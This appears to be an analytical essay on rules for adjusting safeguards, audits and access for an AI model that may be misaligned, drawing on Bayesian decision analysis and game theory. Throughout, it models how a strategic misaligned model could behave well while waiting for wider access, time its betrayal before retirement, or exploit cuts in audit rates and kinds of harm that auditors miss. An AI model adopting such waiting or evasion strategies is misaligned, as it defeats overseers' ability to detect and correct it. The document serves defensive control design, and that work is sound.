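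A more precise credence wouldn't have helped much here. With the original harm figures, medium safeguards are best anywhere between 5% and 75%, so a developer that can't tell 10% from 50% still makes the right choice. A developer that underestimates the harm by a factor of ten makes the wrong choice. A credence of 10% can be too low by a factor of ten at most, because credences can't exceed 100%, but an estimate of the worst harm could be too low by a factor of a thousand.

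Uncertainty about the harm can also raise the average. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that a misaligned model would do 100 units of harm a week under light safeguards, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the figure is 10,000. The average is 1,090, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case, so someone has to examine that case closely. Banerjee and Raju suggest considering how severe an outcome would be, how many people and systems it could affect, and how quickly the effects could spread.

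The harm figure should also assume that a misaligned model acts when it can. A misaligned model that is waiting for a better opportunity does little harm in the weeks before it acts. If the developer averaged in those weeks, the figure would be lower, and the developer would loosen the safeguards while the model was still waiting.

For the very worst outcomes, some people would rather limit the risk than put a number on how bad the harm would be. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, analyses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each frontier company may cause, for example at 1% a month. Suppose a misaligned model under light safeguards had a 1% chance each week of causing an existential catastrophe. At a 10% credence that the model is misaligned, the risk would be about 0.4% a month, and at about 23% it would reach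 the cap. To apply the cap, the developer still needs a credence and an estimate of what a misaligned model would do. A constant risk of 1% a month also adds up to about 11% over a year, so the cap isn't especially strict.

Reducing the possible harm is often easier than establishing whether the model is aligned. If backups and narrower permissions halved both original harm figures, the developer could use light safeguards up to a credence of 10% instead of 5%. The developer can also test whether a backup works, which is much simpler than testing how a model would use an opportunity it has never had.

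### What better information is worth

So far, the developer has picked the level with the lowest expected loss for the coming week. But this week's evidence also improves later choices. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as how much it could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally.

No evidence could be worth more to the developer than learning for certain whether the model is misaligned. At a 10% credence in misalignment, the developer's best choice without this knowledge has an expected loss of 7 units a week. With it, there is a 10% chance that the developer would pause, losing 20 units, and a 90% chance that it would use light safeguards, losing 1. The expected loss is then 2.9 units, so perfect information is worth 4.1 units for each week in which the developer can use it.

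Real evidence is worth less than perfect information. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for companies deciding which AI trials to fund, treats the value of perfect information as only an upper bound and also estimates what the specific trial could reveal. It recommends against a trial whose information is worth less than the trial costs, unless there is another stated reason to run it.

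Evidence has no value for a decision if every possible result would lead to the same choice, as *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) explains. In the running example, an ordinary week changes the credence from 10% to 6.3% if it is clean and to 69% if there is an incident. Medium safeguards are best in both cases, so by this calculation the week's evidence has no value. Yet two clean weeks lower the credence to 3.9%, which justifies light safeguards. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses* warns that looking only one step ahead can undervalue several tests that are useful together.

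A stricter audit could change the decision immediately. Suppose that for 4 extra units this week, auditors could go through the model's stored work closely enough to find something serious 90% of the time if the model is misaligned and 2% of the time if it is aligned. There are two possible results:

1. The auditors find something, which has a probability of 10.8%. The credence rises to 83% and the developer pauses, at a cost of 20 units a week.
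2. They find nothing, which has a probability of 89.2%. The credence falls to 1.1% and the developer uses light safeguards, at an expected cost of 2.1 units a week.

The average loss is about 4.05 units a week with the audit, compared with 7 without it. The audit saves nearly 3 units a week, enough to offset the audit itself during the second week. Its advantage shrinks after that, because ordinary work would have supplied some of the same evidence.

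Information is worth much less when the developer is already nearly certain. Perfect information is worth about 0.4 units a week at a credence of 98%, and about the same at 0.5%. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) reach a related result in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, which models a designer who is unsure how far an AI's aims differ from the designer's own. More precise beliefs about this difference are more valuable when the AI is better aligned on average, and better average alignment is more valuable when those beliefs are more precise. The cost table is consistent with this at high credences, where studying the model has little value because the developer will almost certainly stop using it.

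### What a pause teaches

A pause prevents the harm, but it also means the model's work produces no new evidence. Suppose an aligned model accidentally causes two incidents, which raise the credence that it is misaligned to 98%. The developer will lose 20 units a week for as long as the pause lasts, and there will be no incident-free weeks of work to bring the credence down.

Because of this, a developer just above the 75% threshold may do better to keep the model working under medium safeguards for another week. At 76%, the expected loss from doing so is 20.2 units, only 0.2 more than from a pause. The week has a 69% chance of being clean, in which case the credence falls to 66% and the expected loss under medium safeguards becomes about 1.9 units a week lower than under a pause. But if a misaligned model would do 40 units of harm under medium safeguards instead of 20, the expected loss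 from the extra week is 35.4 units. The argument for waiting therefore depends on the harm estimate, and it is weak when the harm could be irreversible.

Economists who study AI regulation disagree about delay for much the same reason. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) finds that faster adoption is generally better if regulators learn about harms from real use, because the harms come to light sooner. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) find that a society that learns about the risks over time should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later.

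*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company can't scale a technology back once it has expanded it, so going slowly keeps open the option of stopping if bad news arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by limiting how far the technology can expand in each period and adjusting that limit as it learns. An AI developer is usually less constrained than the company in their model because it can withdraw an AI model's permissions, though it can't undo a leak of customer data.

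What a developer learns during a pause depends on how it uses the time. It can investigate the incidents, rerun the tasks that led to them and build better tests, as OpenAI did after its long-running model misbehaved. Gan makes a similar point about pauses in developing stronger models. A lab that uses all its computing power to serve customers during the pause learns nothing new about safety, but if it puts all of it into safety research, the danger from a given model halves every 2.9 months in Gan's main scenario. That figure comes from the AI Futures Project's judgements, because nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

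A pause also makes information more valuable. With the tenfold harm figures, a developer at 10% pauses and loses 20 units a week. Knowing for certain whether the model is aligned would save an average of 17.1 of those units, so the developer should be willing to spend far more on investigation than it would have while the model was working.

### Tightening quickly and relaxing slowly

Light safeguards on a misaligned model lose 76 more units a week than medium ones would, while medium safeguards on an aligned model lose only 4 more than light ones would. The 5% threshold already accounts for this difference, since 4 / (4 + 76) is 5%, so the difference is not a further reason to tighten faster than one relaxes. If the credence were always right, the developer could switch levels whenever it crossed the threshold.

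The better reason is that evidence for relaxing safeguards is usually less reliable than evidence for tightening them. The developer observes incidents directly, but how much a week without incidents counts depends on the assumed rate of harm. Two such weeks might lower the credence to 3.9%, or only to 9.1% if harmful acts are ten times rarer.

Suppose the developer keeps medium safeguards for a third week. If 3.9% was right, it loses about 0.9 units by waiting. If 9.1% was right, and the rarer acts would do as much harm in total, it would have lost more by relaxing the safeguards too early, about 3.3 units a week.

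Frequent switching also takes a lot of work, because engineers have to change permissions and reviewers have to learn new procedures. Suppose the credence is 3.9% and the developer uses a single threshold of 5%. A minor incident with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the credence to 5.8%, a week without incidents lowers it to 3.6%, and another minor incident raises it to 5.3%. The developer changes the safeguards three times in three weeks and gains almost nothing, because the two levels of safeguards are about equally good when the credence is close to 5%.

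Separate thresholds for tightening and relaxing prevent this. Near 5%, the better level saves 80 units a week multiplied by the distance from the threshold. If a switch costs *K* units and the credence will stay about where it is for *T* weeks, a switch pays for itself only when:

distance from the threshold > *K* / (80*T*)

With *K* at 4 and *T* at 4, the distance is 1.25 percentage points, so the developer should tighten above 6.25% and relax below 3.75%. To be more cautious, it can lower both thresholds by 1.25 points, tightening at 5% and relaxing only below 2.5%. In the example above, it would then tighten once and keep the tighter safeguards. Starting from a credence of 10%, it would move to light safeguards after three clean weeks instead of two, once the credence has fallen to 2.4%.

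*SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for systems of AI agents, has a similar asymmetry. An agent loses access to a trust level if it fails to handle that level safely. To move up, it needs a success rate above a threshold such as 98%. The protocol estimates this rate from about 100 recorded cases for a rise of one level, and from 150, 200 or more for a larger rise. But this record measures reliability rather than alignment, so a strategic model could do well on it.

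The details of an asymmetric rule can cause problems. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a rule with six levels of authority. The rule uses a score that combines trust, stability and risk, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score falls by more than 0.10 in one step, the rule immediately cuts the agent's authority to the level that matches the new score. To rise by one level, the agent needs three scores in a row that are at least 0.05 above the top of the score range for its current level.

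They ran the rule on 100 simulated histories in which conditions got worse for 20 steps. They compared it with a symmetric rule that needed three readings to move in either direction. The table gives the average number of those 20 steps in which the agent had more authority than its score justified:

| How conditions got worse | Asymmetric rule | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 |
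| Over 10 steps | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 steps | 15.9 | 9.9 |

The asymmetric rule did very well when the score dropped suddenly. When the same decline took 10 or 20 steps, it never restricted the agent, because no single drop exceeded 0.10. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on how low the score is, but haven't tested it. The data were synthetic and involved no real agent, but the flaw follows from the rule itself, so it would also appear in a real deployment. A developer should therefore tighten safeguards whenever the credence is above the threshold, even if it got there through a series of small oddities.

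Separate thresholds also make a model's safeguards depend on its history. With thresholds of 5% and 2.5%, two models at a credence of 4% can be under different safeguards because the credence fell to 4% for one and rose to 4% for the other. Shihab and colleagues found agents in identical conditions as many as three levels apart. A narrow gap between the thresholds keeps such differences small. Staff need to know why the differences exist, or they may take lighter safeguards as a sign that a model is more trustworthy.

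### Choosing what information the AI may use

A developer can also limit the harm by controlling what the AI knows. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study this in *Friend or Foe* with a medical example. A designer knows that 30% of patients need a treatment, but not which ones. Treating a patient who needs it gains 1, treating one who doesn't loses 1, and not treating a patient gives 0. The designer can show the AI an extra patient attribute, such as the timing of symptoms. The AI then reports how it relates to the need for treatment, and the designer treats any group in which, according to the AI, at least half the patients need it.

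The AI is either aligned and tells the truth, or completely opposed to the designer and lies to do as much damage as it can. Its report still has to fit what the designer already knows. If the attribute separates 10% of patients from the other 90%, a misaligned AI can get the 10% treated unnecessarily. It can't do the same to the 90%, because claiming that half of them need treatment would imply that at least 45% of all patients do, and the designer knows that only 30% do.

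The designer therefore controls the possible damage by choosing the share *q* of patients that the attribute singles out. In the best case, all of them need treatment and the designer gains *q*. In the worst case, none of them do and the designer loses *q*. If α is the probability that the AI is misaligned, the expected gain is:

(1 − α)*q* − α*q* = (1 − 2α)*q*

This is positive when α is below 50%, in which case the designer should let the AI influence 30% of patients, the largest share that could need treatment. When α is above 50%, the designer should give the AI no extra information.

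A middle option appears when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half. Suppose 40% of patients need it and the attribute singles out 40%. A misaligned AI can claim that everyone who needs treatment is in the other group, which would mean that two-thirds of that group need it. The designer then treats 60% of patients, and in the worst case none of them needed it. The designer can prevent this by singling out just under 20% of patients, which limits both the gain and the loss to about 0.2. The best choice is full use of the AI if α is below one-third, this limited use if α is between one-third and one-half, and no use if α is above one-half.

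These three choices resemble light safeguards, medium safeguards and a pause, though the thresholds are much closer together than 5% and 75%. Fudenberg and Liang also consider attributes that can reveal only limited information about who needs treatment. If 30% of patients need it, the designer can still make some use of the AI until α reaches about 71%, because even the patients a misaligned AI picks will include some who need treatment. In coding, a developer could similarly show the model only the files and records a task requires, which limits the damage even if the developer never catches the model misbehaving.

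The model covers a single decision, and Fudenberg and Liang leave repeated interaction to future work. The designer never sees how the treatments turned out, so α doesn't change and a cautious start can't lead to more access for the AI later. A misaligned AI also has no reason to behave well, because there is no later decision to exploit. With repeated decisions, it might give honest reports on 10% of patients until the designer let it influence 30%.

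Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a policy with one round of learning. A regulator either releases an algorithm immediately or tests it in a limited trial first, then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They show that this policy gives the best outcome for society in their model. However, a strategic AI model might behave well only until the trial was over.

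## Designing the rule for a model that may be waiting

The central objection to adaptive deployment is that a strategic model would behave well as long as it expected this to bring a better opportunity to misbehave. Its record would look like an aligned model's, so the deployment rule would give it more access.

The developer can't see whether a model is waiting, but it controls what a model would gain by waiting, because it decides how quickly access grows and how closely auditors check the work. Economists have studied this kind of problem between lenders and borrowers, and between managers and employees, since the 1980s.

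### Why a good record can be an investment

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. He finds that the other person benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate information or doing useful work, and he describes when that person benefits from exploiting the reputation. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, summarise one of his models, in which a lender chooses the size of a loan and the borrower, who may be a friend or an enemy, either invests the money or defaults. The loans gradually get larger.

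A misaligned model that was waiting for a chance to do damage would do useful work in the meantime, perhaps for months. Similarly, an enemy who wants a large loan has a reason to repay small ones first, and the lender benefits from those repayments. The developer's net loss is therefore the damage at the end minus the value of the model's earlier work, and it could still be enormous.

Very little uncertainty is enough to make a reputation worth building. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) analyses a chain store that faces one possible competitor in each of a series of markets. Each competitor sees what happened in the earlier markets before deciding whether to enter. If a competitor enters, the chain can give way and earn nothing, or fight a price war and lose 1. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns more than 1.

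When everyone knows these payoffs, the chain never fights. It has no reason to fight in the last market, because there is no later competitor to deter, so the last competitor enters. The chain then has no reason to fight in the market before that either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market.

Kreps and Wilson add a small probability that the chain is tough, meaning that it prefers fighting to giving way. The chain knows whether it is tough, but the competitors don't. An ordinary chain can now gain by fighting, since giving way even once would reveal that it is ordinary. If a competitor gains 0.5 when the chain gives way and loses 0.5 when it fights, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the chain is tough is enough to keep competitors out while more than ten markets remain. With a 10% chance, the last few markets look like this:

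| Markets left | Probability that the chain is tough | Competitor | Ordinary chain's response to entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | Stays out | Always fights |
| 4 | 10% | Stays out | Fights 78% of the time |
| 3 | 10% | Enters | Fights 33% of the time |
| 2 | 25% if the chain has just fought | May enter | Fights 33% of the time |
| 1 | 50% if the chain has fought again | May enter | Gives way |

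Fighting corresponds to good behaviour by an AI model. By behaving well, a misaligned model gives up an opportunity now but preserves trust that it could exploit later. With five or more markets left, tough and ordinary chains would both fight, so a fight has a likelihood ratio of 1 and competitors learn nothing from it. With three left, an ordinary chain is only a third as likely to fight as a tough one, so a fight is evidence of toughness. The developer learns most from good behaviour when the model has little future use to protect, which is also when a misaligned model is most likely to misbehave.

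The period before a scheduled retirement is therefore risky. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) note in *Building trust* that when both sides know the end date, they generally can't build up the stakes gradually, because the value of the remaining relationship keeps shrinking. A developer that plans to replace a model in June should avoid giving it its widest permissions in May, even if it has a long clean record. A misaligned model may have behaved well only so that it would continue to be used, and it will soon lose that reason.

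Patience also matters. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary chain that puts too little weight on later earnings gives way the first time a competitor enters. A developer would much prefer a misaligned model to reveal itself this early, while it has access to very little.

### How fast the stakes can grow

Joel Watson modeled partnerships in which two partners jointly decide how much is at stake, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray the other. Neither is sure of the other's incentives. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson 1999) examines an outcome in which the partners start small and raise the stakes as they learn about each other. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson 2002) finds that partners with good intentions can cooperate this way however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

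Hua and Watson's later model is closer to a developer's situation because only one side sets the stakes. In each period, a manager chooses how important a project to assign to an employee. If the employee cooperates, both sides gain in proportion to the project's importance. If the employee betrays the manager, the employee gains, the manager loses, and the relationship ends. Only the employee knows how much they would gain from betrayal.

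The manager would like dishonest employees to reveal themselves on small projects. But an employee who expects a much larger project next month has a reason to behave well this month. If the manager raises the stakes slowly to remove that reason, honest employees spend a long time on unimportant work.

A simple case shows where the limit lies. Let *S* be the stakes in this period and *S*′ the stakes in the next. A misaligned model gains *g* for each unit of stakes when it betrays the developer, gains nothing from honest work, and loses all further access after its first betrayal. It gives the next period a weight of δ, so a gain of 1 next period is worth δ today. Its options are:

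- betray now, for a gain of *gS*
- wait one period and then betray, for a gain worth δ*gS*′ today

Dividing one by the other cancels *g*, so waiting pays only when:

*S*′ / *S* > 1/δ

Waiting for *k* periods pays only if the stakes grow by a factor of more than 1/δ*ᵏ*. If they never grow faster than 1/δ in any single period, they can't reach that factor, so no amount of waiting pays. With weekly periods, the limits are:

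| Weight on the next week, δ | Fastest growth that doesn't reward waiting | Time for the stakes to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% a week | 3 weeks |
| 0.9 | 11% a week | 22 weeks |
| 0.99 | 1% a week | 4.4 years |
| 0.999 | 0.1% a week | 44 years |

A developer could accept 11% a week but could hardly accept 0.1%, because at that rate the model would be obsolete before it had done anything important. The developer also doesn't know δ, and a misaligned model might be very patient. Part of δ is the chance that the model will still be in use next week, so a model that expects its developer to replace it soon has less reason to wait. But expecting to be replaced doesn't weaken a model's reason to wait if it thinks its replacement will have the same aims and it cares only that those aims succeed.

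Suppose the developer raises the stakes by 11% a week and would notice any betrayal. Its 10% credence in misalignment is split evenly between an impatient model with a δ of 0.9, which would act in the first week, and a much more patient one. A clean first week rules out the impatient model and lowers the credence to 5.3%, where it stays for as long as the patient model would wait. With slow growth, clean weeks can therefore be evidence against misaligned models, but only those too impatient to wait at the pace the developer has chosen.

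The size of each increase matters, as well as the average pace. With a δ of 0.9, doubling the stakes every seven weeks keeps average growth just below the limit, and a model that has just received an increase gains more by acting than by waiting for the next one. But a week before the next doubling, waiting is worth 1.8 times as much as acting (0.9 × 2). A model that first had a chance to do harm in that week would have a strong reason to wait. Smaller, more frequent increases at the same average pace avoid this problem.

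### What honest work is worth to the model

The limit gets lower if a misaligned model also gains something from honest work. If a period of honest work is worth *w* for each unit of stakes, then waiting one period brings *wS* now and a gain worth δ*gS*′ later. Waiting pays when:

*S*′ / *S* > (*g* − *w*) / (δ*g*)

The limit on how fast the stakes can grow is the rate at which an employee in Hua and Watson's model is indifferent between betraying now and betraying next period. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, the limit is 10% a period if betrayal is worth 100 times as much as a period of honest work, 5.6% if it is worth 20 times as much, and 1.9% if it is worth 12 times as much. At 10 times, the limit is zero, and the employee is willing to work honestly forever at constant stakes.

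Hua and Watson call an employee like that a good type. The term is a little misleading for AI, because it includes a misaligned model that behaves well only because continued use is worth more to it than anything it could take. Such a model is safe to use only until it loses the prospect of continued use or gains access to something much more valuable, so the developer can't treat it as aligned.

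Both formulas assume that the gain from betrayal rises smoothly with the stakes. A misaligned model might instead have a single goal, such as controlling a production system, and gain nothing from betrayal until it has the access it needs. Waiting is then the better strategy, however slowly the stakes grow. The developer may also fail to notice when the stakes go up. If another team connects a database to a tool the model already uses, the model's opportunities can suddenly double without any change to the deployment rule.

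Starting small has a drawback even when it works. Kartal and colleagues compare a game with high, low and no trust to one without the low level. In one version, a sender who gives low trust gains 8 points if the receiver returns it and loses 4 if the receiver defaults. A sender who gives high trust gains 32 or loses 24. When trustworthy receivers are rare, adding the low level makes both sides better off, because the sender would otherwise not trust anyone. When they are common enough, the sender would have given high trust anyway, and a cautious start can lower the two sides' combined payoff.

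In their theory, the sender never does worse when the lower levels are available. The receiver bears the losses, and in an AI deployment the users waiting for a useful model are in a comparable position. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to be too slow from the users' point of view.

### What the ability to commit changes

A limit on growth works only if the developer keeps to it, and good behaviour by the model makes it tempting not to. Suppose the rule allows 11% growth a week, and the developer believes that any misaligned model would act in the first week. If the model behaves well that week, the developer concludes that it is aligned, sees no point in months of slow expansion, and gives it full access in week two.

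If a misaligned model expects the developer to expand its access after a clean first week, it will wait. Full access might be worth ten times as much to it as the access it has in week one, far above the 11% limit. Both kinds of model would then have a clean first week, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence should have stayed at 10%.

Hua and Watson describe an outcome with the same weakness. Every dishonest employee betrays the manager in the first period, but the planned stakes don't reach their maximum until period 30. After one period without a betrayal, the manager is certain that the employee is honest and wants to jump straight to period 30. In another outcome, every dishonest employee waits until the stakes reach their maximum to betray the manager. When period 30 arrives, the manager expects the betrayals and would rather repeat period 29. A developer in that position might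 repeatedly promise full access and then postpone it.

A manager who can commit to a plan may prefer either early or late betrayal, depending on how much harm betrayal does. If the manager loses more from a betrayal than even the most tempted employee gains, the best plan brings every betrayal into the first period. If the manager's loss is smaller than every dishonest employee's gain, the best plan has dishonest employees wait until nearly the end, because they do useful work in the meantime. Sabotage or a large data leak could easily harm a developer much more than it would benefit the model, which is a reason to design for early betrayal.

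A manager who can't commit to a plan learns more slowly. Hua and Watson look for plans that the manager would never want to change midway by skipping ahead or stalling. Under these plans, the stakes start low and rise gradually, and dishonest employees betray the manager a few at a time, starting with those who have the most to gain. Watson's 2002 paper finds that when partners can commit, honest and dishonest partners quickly become distinguishable. Commitment therefore gives a developer useful evidence sooner, while less is at stake.

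The starting stakes also depend on what a betrayal would cost. When the periods are very short, Hua and Watson's equations imply:

starting stakes as a share of the maximum = *q*^(1 + *rc*)

Here *q* is the probability that the employee is a good type, *r* is the rate at which both sides discount the future, and *c* is the cost of a betrayal compared with what good work earns in one unit of time. With *q* at 90% and *r* at 0.1, the results are:

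| Cost of a betrayal, *c* | Starting stakes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89% of the maximum |
| 30 | 66% |
| 300 | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.002% |

A developer shouldn't take these percentages literally, because they come from a model in which the manager notices every betrayal. Still, the same 90% confidence justifies anything from almost full access to almost none, depending on the damage a betrayal could do.

The rule needs levels of access between full and none. If the manager could offer only the largest project or nothing, they couldn't build a trusting relationship once good types were rare enough. A developer that can only switch a model fully on or off has the same problem, and building a workable medium level may help the developer more than a better estimate of how likely the model is to be aligned.

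Nobody can make a company's commitment perfectly binding, but the developer can make its own harder to break by writing down the maximum growth in access and requiring approval for exceptions from people whose own deadlines don't depend on the model. Keeping to the rule matters because exceptions reveal something about the developer. In a second model by Kreps and Wilson, the competitor has a reputation too, because it may be the kind that enters whatever happens. If it ever stays out, it reveals that it isn't that kind, and from then on it behaves as an ordinary competitor would. Similarly, a developer that skips a promised audit to meet a launch date shows that it will break its rule under pressure.

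### A limit on uncaught acts

The growth limit depends on the model's patience, which the developer doesn't know. A different calculation limits how many harmful acts go uncaught without using δ, the credence, or any assumption about when a misaligned model would act. It requires two things:

- The developer catches each harmful act with a probability of at least *d*, regardless of what happened with earlier acts.
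- The first catch ends the model's use.

Each harmful act adds, on average, *d* to the number of caught acts and 1 − *d* to the number of uncaught ones. Over the whole deployment, the expected number of uncaught acts is therefore at most (1 − *d*)/*d* times the expected number of caught acts. Since use ends at the first catch, there can be at most one caught act. This gives:

expected number of uncaught acts ≤ (1 − *d*) / *d*

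If *d* is 0.5, for example, the first act has a 1/2 chance of going uncaught. A second act can happen only if the first went uncaught, so the chance of a second uncaught act is at most 1/4, and of a third at most 1/8. The limit keeps halving with each further act, and the whole series adds up to 1.

| Chance of catching each act, *d* | Most uncaught acts to expect |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
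| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 99 |

Waiting doesn't get a misaligned model past this limit. The expected number of unseen defections stays at or below it whether the model starts in the first week or after two clean years, and whether it defects all at once or one act at a time. The trusting strategy in Perret and colleagues' game checks one round in ten, so it would let through at most nine unseen defections on average.

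The limit applies to the average number of uncaught acts, and a particular deployment can exceed it. The chance of at least *k* uncaught acts is at most (1 − *d*)*ᵏ*. When *d* is 0.5, the chance of seven or more is below 1%. When *d* is 0.1, the chance of 20 or more can be as high as 12%. The caught act may also do damage before anyone finds it. Including that act, the expected total is at most 1/*d*, which is 2 when *d* is 0.5 and 10 when *d* is 0.1.

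The assumption most likely to fail is that *d* applies to every harmful act. Suppose auditors always catch half of the kinds of harmful act and never catch the other half. Their average success rate is 50%, but a model that commits only the kinds they miss can continue indefinitely. The developer therefore has to use the success rate for the kinds auditors are worst at finding, and it may not know that rate. Choosing tasks at random doesn't make auditors better at recognising harm.

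Delay also weakens the limit. If the developer audits work a week after the model does it, the model can commit more harmful acts after the one that gets it removed, so the developer has to add to the limit as many acts as the model could commit in that week. Running many copies at once can also weaken the limit. If one caught act ends the use of every copy, the limit covers all of them together, apart from acts already under way, but if it ends the use of only the copy that committed it, 50 copies have 50 times the limit.

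### More than one catch

Ending use at the first catch may be too strict, since aligned models also have accidents. If an aligned model causes a harmful-looking accident in 2% of weeks, a developer that treats each one as a catch would stop using the model after about a year on average. One solution is to allow a few catches. If use ends at the *m*th catch, the expected number of uncaught acts is at most *m*(1 − *d*)/*d*. With *d* at 0.5, ending use at the third catch instead of the first raises this limit from 1 to 3.

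Another solution is to count only incidents that investigators judge to be deliberate. Investigators will wrongly excuse some deliberate acts, and these must count as uncaught. If auditors find half of the deliberate acts and investigators recognize 80% of those as deliberate, then *d* is 0.4 and the limit is 1.5.

A rule based only on credence may provide no such limit. In the earlier example, one serious incident raises the credence from 10% to 69%, and the developer moves to medium safeguards. If each clean week then has a likelihood ratio of 0.61, eight clean weeks bring the credence down to 3.9%, and the developer returns to light safeguards. This cycle of an incident followed by eight clean weeks could repeat indefinitely.

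A strategic model could produce those clean weeks whenever it needed them. The developer therefore needs a separate count of deliberate incidents, and clean weeks should never reduce it. The developer should remove an incident from the count only because of evidence about the incident itself, such as proof that a faulty setup file caused it.

### Setting a minimum audit rate

Since the limit depends on *d*, a developer that audits less after good behaviour also raises the limit. Suppose auditors recognise every harmful act they examine, and only audits can catch such acts. The developer starts by auditing half of the model's tasks at random and halves that share after every clean month. After four clean months, it audits about 3% of tasks, and the limit on expected uncaught acts has risen from 1 to 31.

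Cutting audits this quickly also rewards waiting. If each harmful act brings the same gain and the model can commit them in quick succession, the value of starting to misbehave rises 31-fold in about 17 weeks. For a model with a δ of 0.9, that growth would have to be spread over at least 33 weeks to avoid making waiting worthwhile. A developer can therefore raise the stakes too quickly by cutting audits, even if it keeps the model's permissions fixed.

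The solution is a minimum audit rate that good behaviour cannot lower. With a minimum of 20% in this example, the limit never rises above 4, even if the clean record comes from a misaligned model that is waiting. Good behaviour can still earn the model other benefits, such as fewer delays, less frequent approval requests and more tasks of a familiar kind.

The developer can calculate the minimum from the harm it is willing to accept. If each uncaught act does at most *H* units of harm and the developer will accept an expected total of *B* units over the whole deployment, it needs:

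*d* ≥ *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If *H* is 2 units, or $20,000, and *B* is 10 units, *d* has to be at least 1/6, or about 17%. If auditors recognise 90% of the harmful acts they examine, they need to audit about 18.5% of tasks at random, or 185 of the model's 1,000 tasks a week, which is expensive. If the model can do this kind of harm in only 100 of those tasks, auditing 19 of those 100 at random each week is enough, provided the developer is right about which tasks they are.

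None of these figures depends on how likely the model is to be misaligned. A developer that trusts its estimate of that probability (its credence) can multiply the limit by it. With a credence of 10% and a *d* of 0.1, the developer should expect at most 0.9 uncaught acts instead of 9. But a strategic model could lower a wrongly calculated credence just by behaving well, so the developer shouldn't use the credence to set the minimum audit rate, only to decide how far above the minimum to go.

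The limit is no help when a single act could be catastrophic. With *d* at 0.9, the developer should expect at most 0.11 uncaught acts, but there is still up to a 10% chance that the first attempt goes uncaught. If auditors catch an attempt only after it has succeeded, ending the model's use is too late to prevent the harm. For such acts, the developer has to withhold the access that makes them possible or have someone approve every relevant action before it takes effect, however good the model's record is.

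## Testing the rule before relying on it

A finished deployment rule contains about a dozen estimates, such as how often a misaligned model would do harm, how much of that harm auditors would notice and what each safeguard level costs. It is hard to foresee how these estimates will work together, even if each is reasonable. It makes sense to simulate the rule first, because a developer that tests it in a real deployment is already taking the risk the rule is meant to control.

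Drug researchers have a well-developed way to test a rule before relying on it. In an adaptive trial, they change something partway through, such as the number of patients, according to a rule they set before the trial began. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline that the US drug regulator developed with its counterparts abroad, explains how to simulate such a trial. Researchers choose the treatment's true effect, run the trial many times on a computer, and count how often the rule leads them to a wrong conclusion. An AI developer can test its rule for adjusting safeguards in the same way, using simulated models whose alignment it has chosen.

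### The procedure

1. Write the rule down in enough detail that a computer could apply it.
2. Run it on simulated models that are aligned, unreliable and strategic.
3. Run fixed safeguards on the same simulated models.
4. Repeat all of this with different values for every assumed number.
5. Judge each option by its result in the worst plausible case.

The written rule has to specify when the developer recalculates its credence, which incidents count as evidence and what likelihood ratio each one gets, where the thresholds are, and what each safeguard level includes. Writing the rule as a program is a good check, because the program will fail wherever the rule depends on an unstated judgement.

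The aligned model in the simulation should have occasional accidents. The unreliable model is also aligned but has many more accidents, which tests whether the rule wrongly treats carelessness as evidence of misalignment. For the strategic model, the developer can use a computer search to find the most harmful times to start and stop misbehaving. The developer should run this search both for a model that has access only to its current safeguard level and for one that also has access to the developer's credence. Even without that access, a model can infer something about the credence when its permissions grow.

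A simulation can base some of an AI's strategic behaviour on measurements. *The Confidence Game* (2026) simulates an AI agent that exaggerates its confidence to a user, who updates by Bayes' rule and decides whether to delegate. The agent's behaviour in the first of two rounds comes from experiments, which found that it depended on how much the user trusted the agent and how much was at stake in later interactions. Its behaviour in the second round is assumed, because the experiments covered only the first. It exaggerates as much as it can, which is its best strategy when no later round remains.

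The simulated misaligned models also need to differ in how often they do harm. Zhou and colleagues tested their auditing methods on simulated systems with no weakness or a small, medium or large one, repeating each test 100 times. A developer could include models that do harm in 1 in 1,000 tasks, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Estimating the rate of rare errors takes many more than 100 repetitions. If the true false-alarm rate is 1%, an estimate from 1,000 simulated deployments will usually fall between 0.4% and 1.6%. The FDA draft mentions 100,000 or more repetitions for this kind of estimate, which is practical when simulating a week takes only a few multiplications.

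The test should include fixed safeguards as a comparison, because a complicated rule may do no better than a simple one. In its draft, the FDA asks for a benchmark whose performance researchers already understand well, such as a trial that doesn't adapt, and expects a compelling reason for choosing anything more complex. The MRC Biostatistics Unit, a research group at Cambridge, objected in its comments on the draft that trials that don't adapt should need an equally clear justification when a lot is uncertain. That seems right for AI too, since a developer that never changes its safeguards is also relying on its first estimate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) reports experiments in which continued monitoring with the power to revoke approval cut violations from 12 to about 3.8 per 24 tasks, but also reduced the amount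 of work done.

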